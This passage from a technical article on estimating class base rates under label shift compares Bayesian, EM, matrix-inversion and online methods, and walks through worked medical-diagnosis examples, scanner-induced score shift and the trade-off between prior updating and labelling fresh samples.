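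The Bayesian estimates were about as accurate as matrix inversion when the dominant class made up 50% to 90% of cases, and when the classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 95%. With very few unlabelled cases, the inversion method of Lipton and colleagues was slightly worse than the others. In the 2023 version, a uniform prior and a mildly informative one gave similar results, as expected, because the second was equivalent to adding one imaginary case to each class. An operator who only needs a point estimate from an informative classifier therefore gains little from the Bayesian model.

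The gain is larger when the classifier can hardly tell some classes apart. In one experiment in Ziegler and Czyż, the classifier recognises class 1 correctly 96% of the time, but predicts class 2 for 50% of true 2s and 48% of true 3s. The experiment uses 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, and the true new rates are 50%, 35% and 15%. On average, the classifier then assigns only four more cases to class 2 than to class 3. That difference varies randomly by about 23 cases, so the data contain almost no information about how the remaining 50% divides between the two classes.

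The Bayesian posterior was correctly narrow for class 1 and wide for the other two. Ziegler and Czyż also tried matrix inversion with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled data to show how much it varies. The bootstrapped estimates were poor for all three classes, and two of the three inversion methods often gave negative rates. The estimates became stable only with about 10,000 cases in each set.

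In another experiment, the classifier predicted fewer categories than there were true classes, so no amount of data could determine every base rate. Matrix inversion therefore performed poorly, but the Bayesian model still estimated the base rates of the classes about which the predictions were informative.

Ziegler and Czyż also tested what happens when the confusion matrix differs between the two sets. When the classifier's accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points, the typical error stayed moderate for both the Bayesian model and matrix inversion. With larger changes, their errors grew. The posterior doesn't widen to reflect such a change, because the model assumes the confusion matrix is the same in both sets.

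A model with wrong assumptions can produce a narrow interval that misses the true value. Ziegler and Czyż drew 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled measurements from two heavy-tailed distributions and fitted four Bayesian models, repeating the simulation 200 times. The model that wrongly assumed normal distributions gave credible intervals that were systematically too narrow, and the problem grew with the sample size. Intervals from a model with the right distributions contained the true value about as often as they should, as did those from the count model with the measurements sorted into 5 or 10 bins. Binning discards information, so the posterior with 5 bins was wider, but it requires no assumption about the shape of each class's distribution.

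The only real application used cells from four brain tumours, sorted into seven types by their gene activity. The researchers trained a classifier on two tumours, used the third as the labelled set and estimated the cell types in the fourth. Matrix inversion failed because the estimated confusion matrix had no inverse. The Bayesian estimates were close to the true proportions, with wide uncertainty for the two rarest types. Counting the predictions did about as well, because the classifier was good, and EM on uncalibrated scores was among the worst methods. Because the experiment involves a single pair of tumours, it shows little more than that the model can run on messy data.

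The Bayesian method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* sorts the scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases, then estimates how positives and negatives are each distributed across the bins. It uses uniform priors throughout.

The method distinguishes the base rate in the population the deployment cases came from from the share of positives among the cases at hand, which is easily confused with it. In a batch of 250 patients from a population with a 10% base rate, the share of positives typically differs from the base rate by about 1.9 percentage points. A hospital that has to find beds for this week's patients needs the share in the batch, while a hospital planning for next month needs the population rate.

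The researchers built 1,010 test batches for most of their data sets, covering base rates from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, and checked how often 90% intervals contained the true share. When the AUC was at least 0.86, or there were more than half as many labelled as unlabelled cases, the method had narrower intervals than any alternative while containing the true share often enough. EM with the bootstrap came second on width, and its point estimates were as good or better. With only 250 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled product or film reviews, EM's intervals were at least as narrow on two of the three data sets. Using 16 or 32 bins instead of 8 sometimes made the intervals miss the true share too often.

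### When the rate moves under the posterior

All of these models treat the deployment cases as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the base rate is moving, the order matters because the latest cases are better evidence of today's rate than the earliest ones. Ziegler and Czyż mention epidemics as an example where the assumption fails, since outbreaks create correlations between people that can carry over into the sample.

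Suppose an operator has true labels for every deployment case, which removes all uncertainty about the classifier. The first 5,000 cases contain 500 positives, then the base rate falls to 1% and the next 1,000 contain 10. Updating a uniform prior on all 6,000 cases gives a Beta(511, 5491) posterior, with a mean of 8.5% and a 95% credible interval from 7.8% to 9.2%.

The current base rate of 1% is far outside this interval. The estimate of 8.5% is fair for the average rate over all 6,000 cases, but the model assumes that the rate never changed, so it treats 5,000 outdated cases as direct evidence about the current rate. If the rate stays at 1%, the estimate will take another 39,000 cases to fall to 2%, and the interval will keep narrowing meanwhile.

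### Forgetting old cases

A common remedy is exponential forgetting, in which the operator multiplies the running counts of positives and negatives by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new case. With a factor of 0.999, a case 1,000 cases old counts for 0.37 of a new one, and one 5,000 cases old counts for less than 0.01. The two counts together never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − factor), which is 1,000 cases for a factor of 0.999 and 200 for 0.995.

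With a factor of 0.999, the total weight after the first 5,000 cases is about 993, of which 99 is positive. Over the next 1,000 cases, those figures shrink to 365 and 36.5, while the new cases add a weight of 632, of which 6.3 is positive. The new estimate is 42.8 ÷ 997, or 4.3%. The same calculation with 0.995 gives 1.1%. The last column of the table shows the drawback, which is how much the estimate would vary by chance if the rate had stayed at 10%.

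| Forgetting factor | Estimate after the drop to 1% | 95% credible interval | Standard error if the rate had stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 7.8% to 9.2% | 0.4 points |
| 0.999 | 4.3% | 3.1% to 5.6% | 0.7 points |
| 0.995 | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.9% | 1.5 points |

The faster factor catches up with the drop, but when the base rate is steady, its standard error is nearly four times that of the full history. At a steady rate of 1%, that would be 0.5 percentage points, half the rate. After 1,000 cases, the middle factor's estimate is still wrong and its interval excludes the true rate. The credible intervals here treat the faded counts as ordinary cases, so they don't account for lag.

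The best factor also depends on how the rate moves. If the rate changes by a steady δ per case, the estimate lags it by about δ ÷ (1 − factor). Suppose the fall from 10% to 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 cases. With a factor of 0.999, the lag is 0.9 points and the random error halfway through the fall is about 0.5 points. With 0.995, the lag is 0.2 points but the random error is 1.1. The total errors are nearly equal, and a factor of about 0.998 does better than either. For a sudden drop, 0.995 was clearly better. An operator therefore needs some idea of how fast the rate can change, which is itself a kind of prior.

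*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) analyses a moving average of this kind for unlabelled cases. The method corrects each score to the current base rate, then moves the base rate a small step towards the corrected score. A cap on the change per case keeps errors from compounding. According to one theorem, if the true rate moves by at most δ per case and the step size is proportional to √δ, the expected error is at most proportional to √δ.

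This bound looks too optimistic for small δ, because random error shrinks with the fourth root of δ, more slowly than the bound. In the gradual decline above, the step size √δ, which plays the role of 1 minus the forgetting factor, is 0.003. That gives a lag of 0.3 points, in line with the bound, but a plain moving average with that step size would also have a random error of about 0.8 points, even with true labels.

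The method also mixes in a second signal, the share of recent cases whose likelihood ratio is above 1. For an operator who has only flags, this is the share of cases flagged, which adjusted count corrects from 5.85% to 1% in the running example. The operator should make the same correction before mixing in this signal.

### Tracking the rate without labels

Forgetting increases random error more without labels, because flags carry less information than true classes. If the operator in the running example applied a factor of 0.995 to the flags, the random error in the estimated base rate would be about 1.4 percentage points at a true rate of 1%. This doesn't include the error from the test set.

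Any error in the specificity measured on the test set is the same every week, however, so most of it cancels when the operator compares two weeks. With 10,000 unlabelled cases before and after a drop from 2% to 1%, the standard error of the estimated drop is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the current rate. With 100,000 cases on each side, the standard error of the drop is about 0.13 points. The operator can therefore use unlabelled data to estimate fairly precisely how many points the base rate has fallen, but its level remains uncertain. The operator cannot conclude that the rate has halved, because a fall from 3% to 2% would also fit the data.

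In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues studied classifiers that receive one case at a time while the base rates keep changing. They turn each prediction into an estimate of the current base rates by multiplying it by the inverse of the confusion matrix. In the running example, a flagged case gives an estimate of (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 112%, and an unflagged case gives −6%. Neither is a possible base rate, but the estimates are right on average. When 5.85% of cases are flagged, they average 1%.

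The methods differ in how they combine these estimates. One averages all of them since the start, another averages only the most recent ones, and a third uses online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the prior correction slightly after each case in the direction that should lower the estimated error rate.

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on a stream of 100,000 images based on CIFAR-10. Dogs made up 55% of the images in one mix of classes and cats made up 55% in another, with every other class at 5%. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. The "best fixed correction" is the single set of weights that works best over the whole stream, which nobody could know in advance.

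| Method | Constant mix | Gradual change | Switch every 1,000 images | Switch every 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.43 | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed correction | 7.78 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Average of the whole past | 7.68 | 10.36 | 10.25 | 10.33 |
| Average of the last 1,000 | 7.74 | 9.52 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Average of the last 10,000 | 7.67 | 9.53 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
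| Online gradient descent | 7.78 | 9.75 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Averaging the whole past never does much better than the best fixed correction, and it has the same fault as the posterior that stayed at 8.5%. A window of 1,000 images works very well when the mix switches every 10,000 images, but badly when it switches every 1,000. Just after each switch the window contains only the previous mix, and by the time it has filled with the new one, the mix switches again. Seasonal diseases pose a similar risk if an operator's window happens to match the length of the season.

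Wu and colleagues recommend online gradient descent because it was never bad, though it was never the best by much. They also prove that its average error exceeds that of the best fixed correction by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The best fixed correction is a modest standard when the rates keep moving. With a switch every 10,000 images, the window of 1,000 beat it by 2.4 points.

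The differences were smaller under real drift. Wu and colleagues classified computer-science papers from the arXiv preprint server into 23 subject categories, taking the papers in order of submission. Over the last 58,437 papers, the uncorrected classifier misclassified 27.2%. The best fixed correction misclassified 25.6%, as did averaging the whole past, and the two versions of gradient descent misclassified 25.5% and 25.7%. Averaging the last 100 papers misclassified 30.1%, worse than no correction, because 100 papers are too few to estimate 23 base rates. In this stream, correcting the base rates once reduced the error by about 1.6 percentage points, and tracking them over time gave almost no further improvement.

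### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods put a Dirichlet prior on the base rates and estimate them with EM. In the EM step, the prior adds imaginary cases to the sum of each class's corrected scores, and the number added is the class's parameter minus one. For use without outside knowledge, an earlier method fixed the parameters by a rule of thumb, the same for every class. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* instead updates them at each iteration, in proportion to the current estimate of the base rates.

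The researchers measured the gap between true and estimated rates as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate, and averaged each result over 100 trials. The table shows two of their harder settings, in which the classes differ widely in size and the classes common in training are not the ones common in deployment.

| Method | CIFAR-100: divergence | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: divergence | ImageNet: accuracy |
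|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM without a prior | 0.190 | 63.4% | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| Fixed Dirichlet prior | 0.103 | 63.2% | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| Dynamic Dirichlet prior | 0.079 | 63.3% | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| Dynamic prior, one case at a time | 0.108 | 63.1% | 0.224 | 52.2% |

On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the prior more than halved the divergence but left accuracy unchanged. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it clearly improved both. It may not be working as a prior in the usual sense, because its parameters follow the current estimate and so add no outside information. Once the iterations converge, the constant that sets its strength cancels out, leaving only one case subtracted from each class. The improvement over plain EM therefore probably comes from the method moving slowly away from its starting point, where all classes are equally common.

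The same constant controls the version that processes one case at a time. A large value means small steps, so the estimate is slower but more accurate, much like with a forgetting factor close to 1. The estimates took about 1,500 to 2,000 cases to settle on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more on ImageNet. The true rates stayed fixed within each run, so the experiments don't show how well the method follows a rate that is still moving. The method also reports only point estimates.

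The incremental method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, does not track change over time, because it needs the whole batch before it can start and processes cases by confidence rather than arrival order. Zhang and colleagues leave streaming data to future work and report no intervals.

In their experiments, its advantage was largest under mild shifts. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labelled images, bias-corrected calibration and nearly balanced classes, its squared error was 0.0003, compared with 0.0012 for EM and 0.0014 for regularised inversion. On handwritten digits under the strongest shift, with 1,500 labelled images, its error was 0.00028, close to EM's 0.00030. With ordinary temperature scaling, its error was 0.0037, higher than EM's 0.0035 and inversion's 0.0026.

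*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) reports how often its intervals contain the true value. Its method estimates each class's score distribution by placing a small bell curve on each labelled case's scores and adding the curves. Ordinary bell curves suit scores badly near 0 and 1, because they extend below 0 and above 1 and treat 0.001 and 0.01 as nearly the same score, although the odds differ by a factor of ten. The new method measures distances between scores as ratios, after pulling all scores slightly towards the middle so that scores near zero don't produce extreme ratios. Without that adjustment, it failed badly on five of the data sets.

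The comparison covers 42 text, tabular and image data sets with 2 to 100 classes. For most of them, the researchers drew 500 batches with base rates chosen uniformly at random from all possible values, and gave every Bayesian method a uniform prior. The table shows each method's average rank on point estimates, where lower is better. It also shows the gap between 95% and the share of the method's 95% intervals that contained the true rate, averaged over the data sets.

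| Method | Average rank | Gap from 95% | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions, with bootstrap | 4.6 | 39.3 points | – |
| Count model of Ziegler and Czyż | 3.9 | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
| EM with a fixed Dirichlet prior | 2.9 | 10.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Ordinary bell curves | 2.1 | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Ratio-based bell curves | 1.9 | 7.9 points | 3.3 points |

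Of the four Bayesian methods, the count model had the least accurate point estimates, but its unadjusted intervals came closest to 95% coverage. They were also wider. This is probably because only the count model treats its estimates from the labelled data as uncertain. The others treat the scores, or the estimated distribution of scores in each class, as exact. In the running example, this would ignore the source of 90% of the variance. The batches came from the same uniform distribution as the prior, so a correct model would have reached 95% coverage on average. The gaps therefore suggest errors in the models, not the prior.

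The adjustment in the last column gives the deployment data less weight, by a factor that the researchers chose using separate labelled batches. It widened the intervals and roughly halved the gaps of the three score-based methods, but it made the count model slightly worse. An operator can make the same adjustment by resampling the held-out test set at many different base rates, though this tunes the intervals to simulated label shift.

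Moreo and colleagues also tried informative priors. When they drew batches dominated by one or a few classes, they gave the Bayesian methods a prior that favoured such batches, though less strongly than the actual sampling did. The Bayesian methods benefited, while the bootstrap methods, which cannot use a prior, got much worse. When they drew batches with nearly equal classes, the methods performed about the same. The prior leaned in the right direction in both tests. They did not test a prior that leaned the wrong way, as last month's base rate would on the first day of an outbreak.

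## When the cases within each class change as well

All the methods for estimating a new base rate from unlabelled cases assume label shift. If the cases within a class have changed, these methods still run, but they treat the change as a change in the base rate.

### A two-point slip in specificity

Suppose the classifier in the running example processes 10,000 deployment cases with a true base rate of 1%, but its specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.93. It flags 90 of the 100 positives and 693 of the 9,900 negatives, for a total of 783 instead of 585. The Rogan–Gladen formula still subtracts 5% for false alarms and gives a base rate of (0.0783 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or about 3.3%.

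The false positive rate can change without any change in the classifier. Suppose 10% of the test-set negatives were borderline cases, such as patients whose lungs were still cloudy after a cold. The classifier flagged 32% of those and 2% of the other negatives, or 5% of negatives overall. If a bad winter raises the borderline share to one in six and the rates for each group stay the same, the classifier will flag 7% of negatives.

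More unlabelled data narrow the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it. If we count only the sampling error in the number of flags, the 95% interval is 2.7% to 4.0% with 10,000 cases and 3.3% to 3.4% with a million. Adding the test set's sampling error widens the first interval to about 1.6% to 5.1%, which still excludes the true rate of 1%. A larger test set from the old population would narrow the interval around 3.3% again.

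The operator would conclude that 300 of the 783 flags are correct, a precision of 38%. Only 90 are correct, a precision of 11%. An operator who learned the 1% base rate from an outside source and used the old sensitivity and specificity would estimate a precision of 15%. Estimating the base rate from the classifier's own flags is therefore riskier than correcting with a known one, because extra false alarms raise the estimated base rate.

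When positives are rare, nearly all of the serious error in the estimate comes from changes in specificity. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.66, as in the futures detector described earlier, the estimate would move only from 1% to 0.7%. If specificity instead rose to 0.97, the formula would give −1.3%. An operator would know that a negative estimate is wrong, but an estimate of 3.3% looks plausible.

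### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Many combinations of base rate and specificity would produce exactly 783 flags. Each row of this table gives one, with sensitivity held at 0.90.

| Base rate | Specificity | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.922 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.930 | 11% |
| 3.3% | 0.950 | 38% |
| 8.7% | 1.000 | 100% |

Label shift picks the third row, because it fixes specificity at its test-set value. Nothing in the deployment data picks it.

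Using scores or whole X-rays instead of flags doesn't remove the problem. Unlabelled data show how often each kind of input occurs, but not how many of the cases with that input are positive, and any share from 0% to 100% is consistent with the counts. Estimating that share therefore requires some assumption linking the old data to the new. Tasche (2026) also shows that covariate shift can account for any set of deployment inputs, as long as every kind of input among them appeared in the old data. This account keeps the old probability of disease for each input and changes only how often each input occurs.

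The five scores in the EM example give very different base rates depending on the type of shift assumed. Under label shift, EM estimated a new base rate of 17.6%. Under covariate shift, the scores need no adjustment, and the base rate is their average, 34%.

Tasche studies a wider assumption called factorizable joint shift. It holds when, for each combination of input and class, the ratio of new frequency to old is the product of one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the class. Label shift is the special case in which the input factor is always 1, and covariate shift is the case in which the class factor is always 1. Every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, so it describes real shifts better than either alone. But the assumption doesn't determine the new base rates, because many pairs of factors with different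 base rates can reproduce the same deployment inputs. Tasche therefore adds a further constraint to narrow them down.

### When the scores were right all along

A prior correction can badly distort scores that are still right after a covariate shift. Suppose that at the earlier clinic, which scored patients by age alone, the disease affects 2% of the young and 18% of the old, and half the patients are old, so the base rate is 10%. The clinic then moves to a district where 70% of patients are old and the risk at each age stays the same. The base rate rises to 13.2%, and so does the average of the uncorrected scores.

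An operator who assumes label shift would instead infer a base rate of 55%. In the original data, 90% of ill patients and about 46% of healthy ones were old. Label shift keeps those two rates fixed, so 70% of the new patients can be old only if 55% are ill. Prior correction then raises an old patient's score from 18% to 71% and a young patient's from 2% to 18%.

These corrected scores average exactly 55%, so they pass the earlier check that corrected scores should average to the new base rate. They will always pass when the operator has estimated the base rate from the same scores, so the check can reveal a mistake only when the rate comes from another source. Suppose the clinic had moved to a district where 10% of patients are old, and a health agency had reported the true base rate of 3.6%. Correcting to 3.6% would cut an old patient's score from 18% to 7%, and the corrected scores would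 average 1.3% instead of 3.6%, revealing the mistake.

Averaging the scores is the right method under covariate shift, but it needs the individual scores. Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* shows that estimating the base rate from flags alone, assuming a flag is correct as often as before, generally fails. The covariate shift assumption may no longer hold once the inputs are reduced to a flag. Suppose half the flagged patients have a 15% risk and half a 45% risk, so that 30% of flags are correct. If nine in ten flagged patients now belong to the lower-risk group, only 18% of flags are correct, although every individual risk is unchanged. In Tasche's example, with one normally distributed measurement, this shortcut missed the true base rate at every threshold. The label shift assumption still holds after the inputs are reduced to a flag, which is why adjusted count can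 work from flags alone.

### Which way the causes run

The direction of causation served earlier as a guide to choosing between label shift and covariate shift. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) works out what that direction implies if populations differ only in how often the causes occur.

- Diagnosis: the disease causes the symptoms. This is label shift, so AUC holds while calibration fails.
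- Prognosis: features such as age and cholesterol cause a later heart attack. Calibration holds while AUC changes.
- Confounding: a third factor causes both, as smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer. Neither calibration nor AUC can be relied on.

He tested this on published validations of heart-disease models. As predicted, AUC varied more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The comparison included 1,170 validations of 342 models, but only 16 of those validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models, so it provides very little evidence for the half of the theory that supports prior correction.

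The guide can fail when the task is grading diabetic eye disease from photographs. The disease causes the damage visible in the photograph, which suggests label shift. But the label is a grade that a person assigned after looking at the photograph, so in that sense the image determines the label. Graders at different sites can also use different cutoffs between grades, so the same photograph can get different labels, which is concept shift.

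*CalibCause* (2026) measured part of this effect. A model trained without EyePACS, a large collection of photographs, scored 0.524 on it for agreement with the graders, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for a model trained on EyePACS. Using 200 labelled EyePACS images to move the first model's four cut-points between grades raised its score to 0.597. The same adjustment gained only 0.011 for the model trained on EyePACS, so most of the improvement came from correcting for different grade boundaries, which updating the base rates could not have done. The rest of the drop reflects both changes in the images and a smaller training set, and the experiment could not separate the two.

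### Sensitivity and specificity in real patients

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, used 6,909 diagnostic accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses to check whether sensitivity and specificity are as stable as clinicians often assume. They divided the studies within each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence and compared each of the upper three with the lowest.

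| Quarter of studies by prevalence | Odds of detecting a positive | Odds of clearing a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 1.47 | 0.47 |

If a test has a specificity of 0.95 in the lowest quarter, an odds ratio of 0.47 means a specificity of about 0.90 in the highest quarter. Sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to about 0.93.

The usual explanation is the spectrum effect. Where disease is common, as in a specialist clinic, patients with the disease tend to be more severely ill and easier to detect. Patients without it are more likely to be near the borderline, because a doctor found some reason to refer them. Murad and colleagues add that an imperfect reference test can produce part of the association. They compared different studies, so their results do not show what happens in one clinic as its prevalence changes.

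This pattern is the opposite of the slip in the running example. If the test set came from the highest quarter and deployment from the lowest, specificity would rise to about 0.976 and sensitivity would drop to about 0.86. With a true base rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 325 of 10,000 cases, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate the base rate at −2%, which might lead the operator to conclude that the disease had vanished.

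However, an operator cannot simply build in the average pattern. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist and found no universal pattern. Disease was usually rarer before referral, yet all seven tests based on signs and symptoms had higher sensitivity there, by 3 to 30 percentage points. The confidence intervals overlapped for all but one of these tests. A stool test for bowel disease had a specificity 19 points lower before referral at one cut-off, but the same specificity in both settings at a stricter one.

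Differences between patients in a single clinic can matter as much. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 for patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 for patients with lower blood pressure. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result means a 30% chance of disease in the first group and a 65% chance in the second. So, as in the earlier example of young and old patients, a change in the mix of the two groups matters even if the base rate stays the same.

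### A new scanner that looked like a new base rate

Outside controlled experiments, several things usually change together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population as differences between two widely used chest X-ray collections. Similar changes happen over time. A review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), describes seven models of acute kidney injury followed for nine years. The models ranked patients about as well throughout, but their calibration degraded because both the event rate and the relation between predictors and outcome changed. Correcting the prior addresses only the change in event rate.

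Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, show how base-rate estimators perform in such a case. Their classifiers separate dividing cells from lookalikes in images of breast tumours. The data contain 4,435 cells from three slide scanners, and they trained on two scanners and tested on the third. The table gives results for one small network, averaged over ten training runs.

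| New scanner | True base rate | Share flagged | EM, bias-corrected scores | Matrix inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS2 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 41% |
| S360 | 35% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| XR | 38% | 58% | 67% | 61% |

The base rates hardly differed, but the scanners shifted the scores. On the S360 the network flagged too few cells, so both estimators underestimated how common dividing cells were. Correcting for these low estimates then lowered scores that were already too low. Across the three scanners, F1 was 0.725 with no correction, 0.521 with EM and 0.545 with matrix inversion. EM with bias-corrected scores won the 2020 comparisons, where researchers had guaranteed label shift by resampling.

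Gao and colleagues also tested the EM correction when the base rate changed, removing cells at random to bring it to 20% or 60% on each new scanner. EM still did worse than leaving the threshold alone in both cases. Their data cover one organ and three scanners, so the size of the harm may differ in other settings, but the mechanism would carry over.

Their own repair adds one constant to the small network's log odds so that its scores on the new images agree with those of a much larger model. This raised F1 to 0.762, matching a threshold chosen using the true labels. Instead of label shift, the repair assumes that the larger model performs well on images from the new scanner. That assumption held poorly for one of the four larger models they tried, and F1 rose by only 0.004.

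Prior correction can still help when a classifier moves to a real new site. The models in *ARMD-Predict* (2026) predict antibiotic resistance before the laboratory has finished its culture. The researchers trained them on three sites, tested them at a fourth, and corrected the scores to the fourth site's resistance rate. Calibration improved, most of all where that rate differed most from the training data. But they used the site's observed rate, which no operator would know in advance, so the result supports the correction step but doesn't test the estimation step.

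### What deployment scores can rule out

Label shift makes a prediction that an operator can test without labels. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, write it as an equation that must hold for the scores, the flags or anything else computed from the inputs. For scores and two classes it says

share of deployment scores in a range = π × share of positives' scores in that range + (1 − π) × share of negatives' scores in that range

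The same base rate π has to work for every range of scores. Flags alone give only one free equation, so in the running example any flag rate between 5% and 90% fits some base rate. A second threshold adds a second equation, so under label shift both thresholds should give the same estimate. The stricter threshold discussed earlier had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.995. If the base rate were 3.3%, about 248 of the 10,000 cases should score above that threshold.

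Suppose the extra false alarms all score above the ordinary threshold but below the strict one. Then only about 110 cases exceed the strict threshold, which gives an estimated base rate of 1.0%, compared with 3.3% from the ordinary threshold. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the operator has good reason to reject the label shift assumption.

Suppose instead that 233 patients without the disease have a different lung condition that looks exactly like it. About 248 cases exceed the strict threshold. Both thresholds give an estimated base rate of 3.3%, as would any other threshold, but the true rate is still 1%. Comparing thresholds fails to reveal the error whenever the new negatives resemble the old positives, which is also when the classifier's flags are most misleading.

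The data from the younger district rule out label shift more clearly. Only 10% of patients there were old, but under label shift the share would have to be between 46% and 90%. Solving for the base rate gives −80%, and EM would return zero. In the older district, where 70% of patients were old, the wrong base rate estimate of 55% fits that share perfectly.

EM offers a similar check for many classes or for whole inputs. The operator can compare how often each kind of input occurs with how often it should occur under EM's final base rates. Tasche notes that a gap remaining however long the algorithm runs suggests that pure label shift could not have produced the deployment inputs. A perfect fit, however, is just as consistent with covariate shift and many mixed shifts.

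Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a scanner that shifts all the scores in one direction shifts both estimates with them. In the scanner results, EM and matrix inversion differed by 4 points on the CS2, where both were nearly right, and by 4 points on the S360 and 6 on the XR, where both were wrong by 23 to 31 points.

Alarms for a change in the inputs have the same limit. As *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains, such a change proves that the base rate has moved only if the cases within each class have stayed the same. Testing for this directly requires true labels from both before and after the change, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Labels from several past sites also help. According to van Amsterdam, a model whose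 AUC holds across sites while its calibration changes is more reassuring than one where both hold, because if both hold, the sites may have been alike.

### A narrower interval with the same assumption

The same problem arises when the deployment data are a language model's outputs and the classifier is an automatic scorer. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up prompt either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or insisted that the subject was real. The scorer flagged unsupported claims in 39.7% of replies to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of replies to the insistent one.

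Crayton measured the scorer's sensitivity and specificity on a separate labelled sample of 48 replies per prompt and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each rate. The difference shrank to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so insisting might have made the models much worse or somewhat better.

A larger calibration sample would narrow this interval. Even with unlimited labelled replies, the 300 target replies per prompt would leave a range of roughly −6 to +12 points around the same estimate, assuming the replies are independent. But Crayton points out that no sample size removes the assumption that the scorer makes the same errors on the target replies as on the calibration sample. There is reason for care even with the neutral prompt, where the scorer's precision was 96% in the balanced calibration sample and 67% in another sample that Crayton had filled with difficult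 replies.

Crayton could check the correction because a second language model had labelled all the target replies. According to those labels, the true rates were 40.0% for the neutral prompt and 47.0% for the insistent one.

| | Neutral prompt | Insistent prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer, uncorrected | 39.7% | 51.0% | 11.3 points |
| Scorer, corrected | 37.2% | 40.3% | 3.2 points |
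| Second model's labels | 40.0% | 47.0% | 7.0 points |

The correction moved both rates further from the second model's labels, and the corrected difference is hardly closer to 7.0 than the uncorrected one. In the calibration sample, the scorer had perfect sensitivity on the neutral prompt. On the target replies it flagged fewer cases than the second model counted as positive, so it must have missed some. With only 48 replies per prompt, this could be due to chance, or the two sets of replies could really differ. A calibration sample of 4,800 would rule out chance, but only labels on the target replies can show whether the two sets differ.

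## Prior updating compared with fresh labels

An operator who labels a random sample of deployment cases doesn't have to assume anything about the kind of shift. If 5 of 500 randomly chosen cases turn out to be positive, the base rate is about 1%, whether or not a new scanner has moved the scores or the specificity has slipped. The question is how many such labels it takes to do better than the free alternative. An operator has four options:

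- keep the old test set's base rate
- estimate the new rate from the old test set and unlabelled cases, which is prior updating
- label a fresh random sample and count the positives
- label a small fresh sample and combine it with the classifier's predictions on many unlabelled cases

### How many labels replace 10,000 unlabelled cases

In the running example, the true base rate has fallen from 10% to 1%. The old test set gives an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 0.95 points, so the estimate is more than nine standard errors from the truth. Prior updating gives 1% with a standard error of 0.89 points.

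Counting positives among m fresh labels has a standard error of √(π(1 − π) ÷ m). Setting this equal to 0.89 points at π = 1% gives

m = 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0089² ≈ 125

So 125 fresh labels match prior updating with 10,000 unlabelled cases and a test set of 1,000. Prior updating looks this weak only because positives are rare here. Matching it would take about 1,000 fresh labels at a base rate of 10% and about 1,200 at 30%.

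The figure of 125 also makes fresh labels look better than they are, because a standard error describes a count poorly when the count is close to zero, and a sample of 125 contains 1.25 positives on average.

| Positives among 125 | Chance | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0% | 0% to 2.9% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| 2 | 23% | 1.6% | 0.2% to 5.7% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 2.4% or more | |

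The Wald interval has zero width when the sample contains no positives, so at this sample size its coverage is about 71% instead of 95%. The credible interval from unlabelled data and a uniform prior ran from about 0.1% to 2.6%. A fresh labelled sample of roughly 300 cases, 3 of them positive, gives an exact interval about as narrow (0.2% to 2.9%). That is still few labels, and the exact interval holds under any kind of shift.

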